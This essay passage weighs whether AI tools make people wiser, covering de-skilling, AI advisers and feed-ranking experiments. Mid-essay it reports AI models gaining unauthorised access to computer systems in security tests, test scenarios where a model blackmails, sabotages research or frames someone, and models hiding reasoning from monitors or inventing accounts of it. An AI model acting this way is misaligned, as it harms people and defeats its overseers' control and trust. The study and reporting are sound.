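1. Managers develop practical wisdom through first-hand experience, reflection and dealing with other people.
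2. Generative AI produces answers from patterns in existing data. It does not experience the workplace or understand what its answers lead to.
3. Managers under intense time pressure use it as a shortcut. They may stop asking important questions, seeking other perspectives and learning from the people involved.
4. They then learn less from experience and depend more on the AI, a process that Lindebaum and colleagues call epistemic de-skilling.
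5. Managers who know they will have to justify their decisions may use AI differently, to challenge their assumptions and explore alternatives. Where the AI cannot explain its answer, they have to work out the reasons themselves. This is epistemic up-skilling.

The paper is theoretical. It predicts which conditions lead to which result, but does not measure how often either happens or how large the effects are.

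The last step is surprising because it makes poor explanations useful. The Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a project plan by the philosopher Seth Lazar and colleagues, instead recommends AI that gives reasons for its verdicts. It describes a hypothetical high court replaced by an AI that rules without explanation. Lawyers would then study how to predict its rulings and stop thinking through the reasons behind them.

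Researchers could test these two predictions against each other by giving managers the same recommendations with or without reasons, requiring half of each group to defend their decisions, and later having everyone handle new cases alone. Accountability may well matter more than explanation, since a busy manager whom nobody questions has little reason to fill in what the AI left out.

### From "it has not lived" to "it cannot help"

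As a set of premises, the argument that machines cannot make people wiser looks like this:

1. Wisdom includes the ability to see what matters in a particular situation.
2. People acquire this ability only by acting, bearing the consequences and reflecting.
3. Machines do not act and bear consequences as people do.
4. So machines do not have this ability.
5. So machines cannot make people wiser.

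The first premise is hard to dispute, but the "only" in the second is too strong. Someone can be told that chicken is wholesome. Aristotle himself advises listening to the unproved opinions of older and experienced people, because experience has taught them to see correctly. Lazar and colleagues concede that people might be able to learn moral judgement purely intellectually, but they expect to show that it takes a sensitivity few could have without relevant experience.

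The fourth step doesn't strictly follow either, because the second premise is about how people learn. A machine might acquire a similar ability another way, perhaps from the enormous amount people have written about their own experience.

But even if machines have no wisdom, they might still help people learn from their own experience. To rule this out, the fifth step needs a further premise, that only something wise can help a person become wiser. Books are an obvious counterexample, though a defender could reply that authors, like teachers, have lived and can pass on their experience. That reply doesn't work for the diary program that Grossmann and colleagues tested, which had no experience to pass on but still seemed to make people's reasoning slightly wiser.

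### When help replaces the exercise

In a better version of the argument, which doesn't depend on what machines lack, Šucha (2026) argues in *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* that AI helps and harms people in the same act. When an AI performs a task, the result is often better than the person would have managed, but the person doesn't exercise the ability that the task required. If the aunt forwards a thoughtful reply from a language model, her niece gets good advice. But the aunt hasn't had to weigh anything, and she may be less ready to advise her niece when the girl phones at midnight.

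Šucha thinks institutions are especially vulnerable. He cites a British government trial in which an AI assistant saved 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes each a day. Savings like these create pressure to cut staff, starting with the junior posts in which people practise judgement and learn it from others. The reports still come out on time, so nobody notices the loss until the system makes a mistake and too few remaining staff can recognise it. Turekian and colleagues likewise argue that junior employees have traditionally learned judgement by doing routine analysis and getting feedback on it.

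Licklider would have called much of that routine analysis clerical, but someone who converts data by hand also learns how differently the experimenters defined their terms. People probably have to find out for each kind of work which tedious tasks improve their judgement and which only take time.

Almost by definition, people don't exercise an ability when a machine does the task for them. Whether the ability declines depends on what they do instead. Lazar and colleagues suggest that robots that shop and cook could leave parents more time for their children, and dealing with an unhappy child surely exercises more judgement than choosing vegetables.

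Šucha proposes that institutions regularly test what their staff can do without the system, and track the gap between assisted and unassisted performance. The gap alone could mislead. Suppose a social worker scores 60 on a set of cases before getting an AI, and a year later scores 80 with it and 60 without it. The gap is now 20 points, but her unassisted score hasn't fallen. Researchers should focus on the unassisted score and compare it with the scores of similar people who never had the tool, since without the AI she might have reached 70 through ordinary experience.

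Researchers could test this argument by randomly assigning new social workers to work without AI, with an AI that recommends decisions, or with one that only asks questions. After a year or more, all of them would handle unfamiliar cases alone, and raters who did not know which group each worker had been in would score their decisions and reasons. If the argument is right, workers who received recommendations would do worse than those who worked without AI, and the loss would be greater where the AI had done more of the judging. If they did just as well, the argument would be wrong for that kind of work.

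Practical wisdom is supposed to take years to form, so a trial that found no loss of it after eight weeks would prove little. A trial with experienced staff could also miss any harm, because they formed their judgement before the AI arrived.

Lazar and colleagues outline a quicker experiment in which participants make moral decisions themselves or leave them partly or wholly to a machine, and then get an opportunity to cheat on another task. More cheating after automation would be worrying, but it would show a short-term change in behavior and provide little evidence about whether participants had become worse at judging hard cases.

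### Practice with simulated cases

The same technology could also give people more practice. The aunt could ask a language model to play her niece, then try several ways of asking about home to see which ones end the conversation. A new manager could rehearse telling someone that they have lost their job. Few managers do this often enough to learn it well from experience, and every real mistake hurts somebody. A model could also withhold its opinion and ask the manager what she would need to hear to change her mind. Lazar and colleagues suggest that an AI should pass a random sample of the decisions it normally handles back to people so that they stay in practice.

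Simulated practice lacks real consequences, and a person risks little by upsetting a simulated niece. Weizenbaum ended his book by arguing that people become whole by accepting risks and learning to trust their own capacity to endure, and he doubted that words like "risk" and "courage" mean anything when applied to machines. But he was also startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with ELIZA, a very simple program, so a rehearsal might feel real enough to teach them something.

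The quality of the feedback may be a more serious problem. The announcement for a 2025 University of Bath seminar warned that management education could become "synthetic" as generative AI spreads, which might undermine practical wisdom. If simulated employees take criticism more gracefully than real ones, a manager who practises on them will learn an approach that fails at work, and more practice will only make her more confident in it. She would need to alternate rehearsals with real conversations and compare how each turned out. Researchers could test whether rehearsals help by asking employees how their conversations with managers went, without telling them which managers had rehearsed.

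## The case for wise machines as advisers

People who face a hard decision often talk it over with someone wiser. Some researchers want to build machines that could take that role, which would require the machines themselves to reason wisely. Johnson and colleagues argue for this partly on grounds of safety. Companies are making AI more capable anyway, and it seems better if those systems also recognise what they don't know and can balance different viewpoints. Johnson and colleagues expect AI to support human wisdom rather than replace it, at least in the medium term. But they leave open whether people who used wise AI would become wiser themselves, or would let the AI manage their thinking and get worse at doing it themselves.

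### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Developers usually train a language model by scoring its output and adjusting the model to score higher. Johnson and colleagues object that this doesn't score the reasoning, so a human judge can reward advice that the model gave for the wrong reasons. Suppose two models both advise the aunt to let her niece stay with a grandmother until the end of term. One recommends this because nobody knows yet why the girl wants to leave, and the arrangement is easy to reverse. The other recommends it because compromises get high ratings. Both would earn the same reward, but only the first is likely to check whether the grandmother's house is safe.

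Johnson and colleagues suggest two changes to training. Developers could train a model to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, such as humility, and then to carry it out. Or they could have the model state both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only when the combination is right. A model that hedged about everything would then miss rewards on questions with a clear answer. Developers could judge what is right by the choices of wise people or by whether the model's explanation is acceptable.

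A model may report a strategy that had nothing to do with its answer. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models make up explanations of their own reasoning, and a model trained for the right combination could learn to add a humble paragraph to advice it would have given anyway. Researchers could check for this by changing the case. If a model's explanation for recommending a temporary arrangement is that the girl's reasons were unknown, it should usually recommend something more definite when the case includes them.

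Training may also not be enough. Johnson and colleagues offer the analogy of a squirrel, which will never talk however much language it hears. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time without explicitly planning ahead, so it may need extra components, such as a checkpoint that pauses it when its confidence is low or a separate module that checks for inconsistencies.

To test such a system, Johnson and colleagues would start with the dilemmas that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. Testers would have to write new, more detailed versions, because the published ones are probably in the models' training data. People would score the reasoning, and other models could take over if their scores agreed with people's. Some dilemmas would concern the AI itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. As with people, a good answer would not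 prove that the model acts wisely. Johnson and colleagues accept that no test replaces real-world experience, and they recommend introducing such systems slowly.

### How well models know their own limits

According to Johnson and colleagues, models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and have trouble judging their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), partly supports this. Most studies found that models could only weakly or moderately tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Models were often overconfident and, unlike people, had difficulty adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had done.

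Some of the newer results are better. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5 and two other models at least 10,000 trials on each of three simple tasks, such as deciding whether a "the" was missing from a sentence. After each answer, the model rated its confidence on a five-point scale. A model that is good at a task also has more information for judging its answers, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for this:

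*M* = meta-*d′* / *d′*

Here *d′* measures how well the model separates the two kinds of sentence, and meta-*d′* is the *d′* that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If *M* is 1, the ratings reflect all the information available. Every model scored above 0.5 on every task, and some came close to 1, but none reached it. The models were also more cautious about giving an answer when the prompt warned that wrongly giving that answer would be risky.

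These results show that models can estimate their own reliability to a useful extent. But the tasks have right answers, so they don't test perspectival metacognition. A model could accurately estimate how likely it is to have missed a "the" and still fail to detect that it has been given only the aunt's side of a family quarrel.

Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which GPT-5, unlike the older GPT-4o, was about as good as people at explaining how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision. This counts somewhat against the comparison with the squirrel, because a later model of broadly the same type had an ability that the earlier one lacked. Other experiments in the survey support rewarding models for more than their answers. When developers also rewarded models for assessing their own performance accurately, the models expressed their uncertainty more faithfully.

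The latest models' explanations may be harder to check than GPT-5's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write out less of their reasoning, raters who score the written part will see less of what produced the answer.

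Recent models also have faults that matter in an adviser. In security tests in 2026, Claude models running without their usual safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A brilliant person with those two faults could still be a dangerous adviser.

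### Whether good dispositions can be trained

Anthropic has tried to train such faults out of its models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. They tested it in fictional situations where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training.

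| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A set of such explained examples about three times as large | about 1% |
| Examples of good advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 1% or less |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

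Examples of good behaviour helped much more when they included good reasons. The advice examples were the most efficient, working as well as the largest set of explained temptations with about one twenty-eighth as much text. They were also less like the test, because the AI only discussed a user's dilemma in them, while in the test it had to act. Most of the benefit came from the final rewrite, in which Claude revised each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

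Kutasov and colleagues also audited the model's behaviour more broadly, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on situations like the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on the held-out parts of the audit. So if a model is trained on a wisdom test, a better result on that same test may not show that it has become wise.

The results support Johnson and colleagues' emphasis on reasons, although Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on good examples rather than rewarding it for choosing a strategy. They also measured whether the model avoided serious wrongdoing, such as blackmail, which is a low standard for an adviser because many people who meet it still give bad advice about teenagers.

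Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, was less optimistic seven months later. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training transferred and some didn't. But developers don't seem able to predict reliably which they will get. This matters for advisers because people need wisdom most in situations that are unlike the training examples. A fair test would leave whole areas of life out of the training. For example, developers could train a model on dilemmas about work and money, then see whether it was equally humble when advising someone about a dying parent.

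### Advisers that help build better advisers

If developers can make an adviser somewhat wise, it might help them make a wiser one. Chris Leong suggested this in a 2024 essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. AI companies hope for an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself and the improved version does so again, faster. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Leong proposes aiming for the same process with wisdom, in a system of people and AIs, perhaps across several cooperating organisations.

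The argument is that wisdom helps people acquire more wisdom. A wiser group is better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which of its assumptions to question, so it should make better choices about how to train its next adviser. Leong thinks the process might need only moderate wisdom to start, and perhaps a less powerful model than an intelligence explosion would, because the wisest people aren't always the cleverest.

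The process might not go far. Suppose the first round adds 10 points on some scale of wisdom and each later round adds half as much as the one before. Every adviser then helps to build a wiser one, but the total gain never exceeds 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 points. An explosion would require the gains to grow from round to round. The group would also need to recognise a wiser adviser. If it slightly preferred advisers that sounded profound, each round would select for sounding profound as well as for wisdom, and the group would have less and less reason to doubt its choice.

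One part of this process already exists. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained other models to do better on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy. It improved results on all ten without making the models less capable. But Anthropic says measuring the success of alignment research is enormously difficult, and these benchmarks measure only specific failures. Leong also admits that intelligence is easier to train than wisdom, because many problems that call for intelligence have known solutions.

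Leong also expects a wisdom explosion to be safer than an intelligence explosion, because reckless people would be less interested in wisdom and worse at producing it. If they did get a wise adviser, it might show them how foolish they had been. That seems optimistic, since reckless people can buy an adviser someone else built and ignore any advice they dislike. Leong acknowledges that they might do this, and that the concept could turn out to be incoherent.

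### Verdicts and questions

An AI adviser could tell people what it thinks they should do or help them work it out for themselves. Philosophers proposed both kinds before language models were good enough to serve as either.

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu adapted an older idea from ethics, that of an "ideal observer" who is fully informed, impartial and consistent. Their adviser would also be impartial and consistent, but it would start from the user's own principles. The aunt might tell it that she cares most about her niece's safety and then about her independence. It would gather the relevant facts and tell her which option best fitted those principles. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this respects the user's autonomy, since the user supplies the values and can reject the advice.

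In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers wanted the machine to improve users' own reasoning through conversation. It would ask users what they meant by their terms, point out gaps in their logic and supply facts, but leave the conclusion to them. For example, it might ask the aunt what she means by "safe", and whether she would give independence the same weight if her niece were a boy.

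An adviser that takes the user's principles as given will serve bad principles as well as good ones. It also assumes that people know what they value before they ask, although the aunt may discover only during the conversation that she is partly worried about offending her sister. The Socratic assistant handles this better, but it is slow, and it isn't neutral because it has to choose which questions to ask. If it asks about everything that could go wrong, the aunt will probably keep the girl at home, and she may believe she reached that conclusion by herself.

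An assistant could combine the two by asking questions first and giving its opinion only after the user has formed one. It could skip the questions in an emergency, such as when the girl phones from a railway station at midnight and the aunt needs to know what to do.

### Advice that nobody can check

Rudolf Laine won the top prize in the essay competition for work on the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. In direct optimisation, a person or program searches through the options for the action with the highest estimated reward in the current situation. In amortised optimisation, they apply a function that already sums up many past cases, so most of the work happened earlier. Laine thinks a lot of wisdom is amortised, which would help to explain why wise advice can be hard to justify.

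One of Laine's examples is manioc, a South American root that can slowly poison people who don't prepare it properly. The traditional preparation is long and seems wasteful. A clever person might discover that the root tastes fine after just boiling, skip the other steps to save time, and fall ill 20 years later without making the connection. The tradition contains the results of generations of trial and error, but the people who follow it may only be able to say that they have always done it this way.

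Language models are also products of amortised optimisation, since training condenses a huge amount of text into a system that responds quickly. They might therefore give good advice for reasons that nobody can state. Delaney's *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, another entry in the competition, argues that developers should avoid building such advisers for now. Delaney defines wisdom as the ability to form good views intuitively, and compares it to the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that picks out promising moves without explaining them. People can easily pass on an intuition but not its justification, and they often think of the reasons they give afterwards. Delaney would prefer a "Peter Singer AI", which works out the implications of common moral intuitions in steps that people can check, to a "Dalai Lama AI", whose many insights they would have to take on trust.

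The competition judge David Manley made a related criticism of Laine, arguing that following an inherited practice is only sometimes wise because some practices spread without benefiting anyone. A wise person also has some idea of why the practice is likely to work and whether it still applies. On this view, which is closer to Johnson and colleagues' account, checking one's intuitions is part of wisdom, so an adviser that couldn't do it would not be wise.

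People trust some judgements that they can't inspect. A Go player can learn from AlphaGo's moves without knowing why it chose them, because the program wins. That kind of trust needs a record of results, and moral and philosophical advice often has no agreed result to record. Being unable to inspect a machine's reasoning is therefore a weaker objection to relying on its forecasts than to relying on its advice about what matters in life.

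Even without a record, the aunt can look into the reasons the adviser gives her, but only those. An adviser steering her toward a conclusion could give her five true reasons and leave out the sixth. This is why Delaney wants AI whose explanations truthfully report what happens inside it. The growth of unwritten reasoning is a problem for that plan. Lindsey's team is working on methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly. These might eventually help specialists catch an adviser that hides its reasons, but ordinary users would still have to trust the specialists.

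### Accepting a verdict without understanding it

Even if the adviser were always right and everyone knew it, many philosophers would still find something wrong with an aunt who simply followed its advice about her niece. She would have a true moral belief but wouldn't understand why it was true. She couldn't explain the decision to her niece except by repeating the adviser's words, and if the facts changed, she wouldn't know whether the advice still held.

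Yet wise people often defer to others, as the cardiologist Daphne did to her junior colleague. But she knew enough medicine to judge whether his view fitted her patient. The aunt could do something similar by asking the adviser what its recommendation depends on and comparing the answer with what she knows about her family.

More is at stake than moral understanding. If the girl is in danger at home, getting her out matters more than whether her aunt understands exactly why she should. An aunt who refused good advice so that she could do her own thinking would be putting her own development before her niece's safety. Deference can also be a stage in learning, as in Vallor's account of how people become honest.

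So the objection doesn't rule out advisers that give verdicts, but it limits what good verdicts can show about the people who receive them. Researchers could test whether an adviser had taught the aunt anything by giving her a new case to judge on her own, similar to her niece's except for one fact that should change the answer. If she had only memorised the verdict, she would probably repeat it.

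## The case that incentives decide what computers do to judgement

A fourth view is that incentives limit what computers do for judgement more than the quality of the tools does. Companies make what customers, managers and advertisers will pay for, which is often speed, lower costs or attention, so developers might learn to build a wise adviser and still find few buyers for it. In the strong form of this view, better tools will achieve little until the incentives change. In a weaker form, incentives only influence which tools people get and how they use them.

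### Reports that nobody reads

In *Management Misinformation Systems* (1967), the management scientist Russell Ackoff wrote that most of the computerised information systems he had seen in companies were disappointing, and some were outright failures. He blamed five assumptions that their designers made:

- Managers mainly lack relevant information.
- Managers need the information they ask for.
- Managers who have the information they need will decide better.
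- More communication between managers makes an organisation perform better.
- Managers only have to know how to use a system, not how it works.

Ackoff thought managers suffered more from too much irrelevant information than from too little relevant information. He had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages. Managers who didn't understand a process asked for everything to be safe, and designers, who understood it even less, gave them more. At one oil company, researchers forecast sales at new service stations from about 35 variables, but another team made better forecasts from traffic flow alone.

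Better tools could fix some of this. Ackoff wanted systems to filter and condense what managers received, and language models are now good at condensing. But the problem in his department store example is harder to fix that way. The store judged its merchandising department by gross sales and its purchasing department by how quickly stock turned over. Suppose merchandising expects to sell 100 coats at a certain price, but might sell 120. It asks for 120, because running out would hurt its results. Purchasing knows the request is optimistic and buys 100. Merchandising finds out and raises the price until 100 is the most it might sell. Purchasing then buys only what it expects to sell at the new price, perhaps 85. If the departments had carried on, the store would eventually have bought and sold nothing. It avoided this by forbidding them to communicate.

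Ackoff admitted that he had caricatured the case. But both managers reasoned sensibly from accurate data, and better data would only have helped them outmanoeuvre each other faster. A purchasing manager who cared about the whole store might have bought more coats, but would have scored worse on the only measure used to judge the job.

Ackoff also visited a company division that had spent about $2 million on computer equipment to control its stock and wanted new equipment at several times the price. He plotted the stock levels of some parts by hand and found that the program often reordered a part when its stock was already at the maximum. The system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. Managers could have asked the same simple questions, but they felt incompetent to judge a computer and feared showing their ignorance in public. Ackoff recommended training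 them, but they probably also needed a boss who didn't punish them for asking.

In 1981 Martha Feldman and James March tried to explain why organisations gather so much information and then ignore it. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises their reasons. The people who collect information are often not the people who use it, so they have little reason to care whether it is relevant. Managers know that others will judge their decisions in hindsight, so they try to cover every possible outcome. People also choose information that supports their side, and their colleagues learn to distrust it. Above all, information is a symbol of proper decision-making, so asking for a report makes a manager look careful even if they have already decided and never read it.

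When a report is only for show, writing it better won't change the decision. AI might make long reports less useful for show, since their length no longer proves that anyone took trouble over them. Organisations could then look for better evidence of good judgement, such as whether a manager's past forecasts came true, or they could ask for even longer reports.

### What employers paid for

Engelbart wanted people to become highly skilled with powerful tools, but few companies accepted the idea. Alan Kay, another computing pioneer, said that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and most people don't want to learn the violin. Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* accepts this explanation for ordinary consumers, who mostly want a camera, for example, to be easy to use. But professionals have good reason to master a difficult tool, so it is less obvious why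 their employers didn't want one either.

Macroresilience argues that employers care about the performance of the whole system, worker and machine together. Suppose an expert with an excellent tool gets 95 decisions in 100 right and costs $200,000 a year, while a clerk who follows a program's instructions gets 92 right and costs $80,000. Unless three more correct decisions in every 100 are worth $120,000 a year, the firm will choose the clerk, who is also easier to replace. The essay's author had worked in derivatives trading and saw banks move as much of their traders' knowledge as possible into software.

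The clerk may not cope when the program fails. A reader of the essay objected that engineers can add backup systems, such as one that stops a faulty self-driving car and turns on its hazard lights. The author replied that in aviation, nuclear power and finance, hidden errors can build up behind the backups and make the eventual failure worse. A firm may also pay only part of the cost of a rare disaster, and the manager who chose the cheaper system may have left before it happens.

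This account is plausible but too sweeping, because companies have also paid for tools that help people think. A spreadsheet lets a manager change one assumption and immediately see what follows, which is close to what Engelbart had in mind. Perhaps augmentation sells when users notice the benefit quickly. Tools for wisdom would then be harder to sell, because a manager may need years to find out whether a decision was wise and can rarely prove that a tool made the difference.

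### How a feed ranks posts

Recommender systems are the best test of the incentives view, because their designers have to write down what they reward. These systems were probably also the first AI that most people used every day. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports about 400 million new posts a day on Twitter (now X), of which each user reads only a few hundred. A typical system removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidates for each user, ranks them and inserts advertisements.

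Platforms earn money from advertising, so they want to keep users entertained. But "entertaining" is too vague to rank posts by, so they predict actions that they can count. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter predicted ten types of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In simplified form, a post's score is the sum of each action's probability multiplied by a weight:

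score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. In the aunt's feed, a stranger's rant about useless modern parents could therefore rank above a youth worker's advice about teenagers who want to leave home if the rant is expected to draw more replies, even if the advice is expected to get more likes.

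| | Advice | Rant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she likes it | 10% | 4% |
| Chance that she replies | 1% | 3% |
| Score, with a like worth 1 and a reply worth 27 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Whether she wants to see more posts like it | Yes | No |

The rant ranks higher because she might argue with it. If a reply counted the same as a like, the advice would score 0.11 and the rant 0.07. The rant moves ahead once a reply is worth more than three likes, so the company's choice of weights determines what she reads.

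Milli and colleagues looked for this gap on Twitter itself. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of them, as well as the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Users rated the tweets in random order. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall, but they preferred the political tweets from the chronological feed.

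Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap in the feeds of 715 US users of X in 2024. Users tended to follow accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that expressed other values. This mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study Republicans' feeds very slightly matched their values. The posts people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to fitted less well. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more. That is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and includes few replies.

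One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing, from about 20 tweets per user, the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own party and about as much towards the other one. With so few tweets to choose from, the simulation could not include many polite ones from the other side. Still, such a feed may give people less practice in seeing other viewpoints.

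### What happened when researchers changed the feed

If engagement ranking damages political judgement, changing the ranking should improve that judgement. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook, tested this during the 2020 US election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the treatment group's feeds, which cut those posts' share of what people saw from about 54% to 36%. These users saw less uncivil language, but the researchers found no measurable change in eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

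Replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed did not change political attitudes either. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. Showing people fewer reshared posts in a third experiment also had no effect on their attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

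These results are strong evidence against the simple claim that algorithms surround people with those who agree with them and make them extreme. Only about a fifth of US Facebook users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw. A 2023 review, *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, concludes that online echo chambers are smaller than offline ones.

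Defenders of the incentives view can reply that switching an algorithm off may not undo what it has already done. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

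This may explain some of the earlier null results, but the researchers randomised people within each group, and only 24% of users had been on the chronological feed beforehand. These users may be unusual, and the algorithm might have affected other people differently. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties. A move to the right or left isn't evidence of worse judgement, but it means a company's ranking can influence users' opinions without their choosing this.

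Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank people's feeds on X (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; results published in *Science*, 2025). A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed. In another, it added more of these posts.

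*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on three platforms around the 2024 US election. One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another did the same but also demoted insults and outrage. A third selected posts that challenged stereotypes about each party, and a fourth selected political posts that a language model predicted both parties would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

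| | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,256 users of X | 9,386 users of X, Facebook or Reddit |
| Length | 10 days, the last 7 with a changed feed | Six months |
| Feelings about parties, on a 100-point scale | 2.1 points warmer to the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more | Gap between own and other party 1.5 points smaller |
| Time on the platform | No significant change | X up 0.32 minutes a day; Facebook down 0.37; Reddit down 0.20 |

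Feeds can therefore influence how people feel about their opponents, at least a little. These small effects are consistent with the Facebook results. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, while the average change that Stray and colleagues found on their index of polarization was 0.027, far too small for the Facebook experiment to detect. That index was one of ten main outcomes, and the change in it passed only the usual threshold for significance, so the result needs replication.

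None of these experiments measured wisdom. Feeling warmer towards opponents might make someone more willing to hear them out, but Stray and colleagues found no change in empathy for the other side. They also found no change in knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, perhaps because posts that challenge people are less pleasant to read.

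Stray and colleagues think the effects might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to post differently. They also point out that they couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. But a platform-wide change could have effects that nobody has predicted. The wider evidence is inconclusive. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cites a systematic review of studies from around the world that found some favourable effects of digital media on democracy in autocracies and emerging democracies, and some unfavourable effects in established democracies.

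### Whether better feeds would cost platforms money

The strong version of the incentives view predicts that platforms lose money when they serve users better. Some evidence fits this prediction. Facebook users spent less time on the site under most of the new rankings, and people who switched to X's algorithm used X more than people who stayed with the chronological feed. But in the trial by Stray and colleagues, time on X went up while hostility went down. X's own ranking was apparently not the best one for keeping these users on the site, so a company that cared only about engagement could have increased time on the site and reduced hostility together.

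Incentives may still explain why platforms rarely try to improve people's judgement. Platforms can count clicks immediately, while a gain in public trust shows up slowly, if at all, and earns them nothing. In *Position* (2026), Enríquez, Pei and Pentland argue that advertising pushes platforms towards divisive content, and they want developers to judge AI for public debate by how informed and representative the discussion is. That would be a better target than engagement, but someone would have to fund the work.

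Forethought has sketched a recommender that would ask users, a few days after they saw posts, which ones had been worthwhile, and learn from the answers. Users could also tell it "I'm looking to be challenged today". It could run as an add-on to existing platforms, which might try to block it, or as a new paid service. Forethought thinks such a feed could succeed despite the incentives, because users should prefer it on reflection. But people also choose apps when they are tired and not reflecting, and many prefer chatbots that flatter them.

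### Notes that need support from both sides

Community Notes, which volunteers write about misleading posts on X, show that a platform can reward agreement between people who usually disagree, not just engagement.

Suppose 200 people rate two notes, and 160 of them lean left. The first note wins over 90% of the left-leaning raters and 10% of the others, a total of 148 votes. The second wins over 65% of each group, a total of 130. A simple vote would pick the first note, but Community Notes would favour the second.

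X doesn't ask raters about their politics. It estimates their viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes, using a model that Wojcik and colleagues described in 2022, when the system was still called Birdwatch:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If a note is popular only with one side, the last term accounts for most of its support and its helpfulness score stays low. X shows a note when that score passes a threshold. Volunteers also have a reason to rate carefully, because they earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual result. This could tempt them to guess how others will rate, but it gives them little reason to post outrage.

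In early tests at Twitter, people who saw a note were less likely to agree with the misleading post or share it. That is a more direct effect on judgement than any of the re-ranking trials found, though each note addresses only one claim. The main weakness is delay, because many people have already seen the post by the time raters on both sides find a note and agree on it. Most proposed notes never get enough agreement to appear, and on the most divisive subjects agreement may be impossible. X's feed also still promotes posts for engagement, so X may spread a false claim widely before correcting it.

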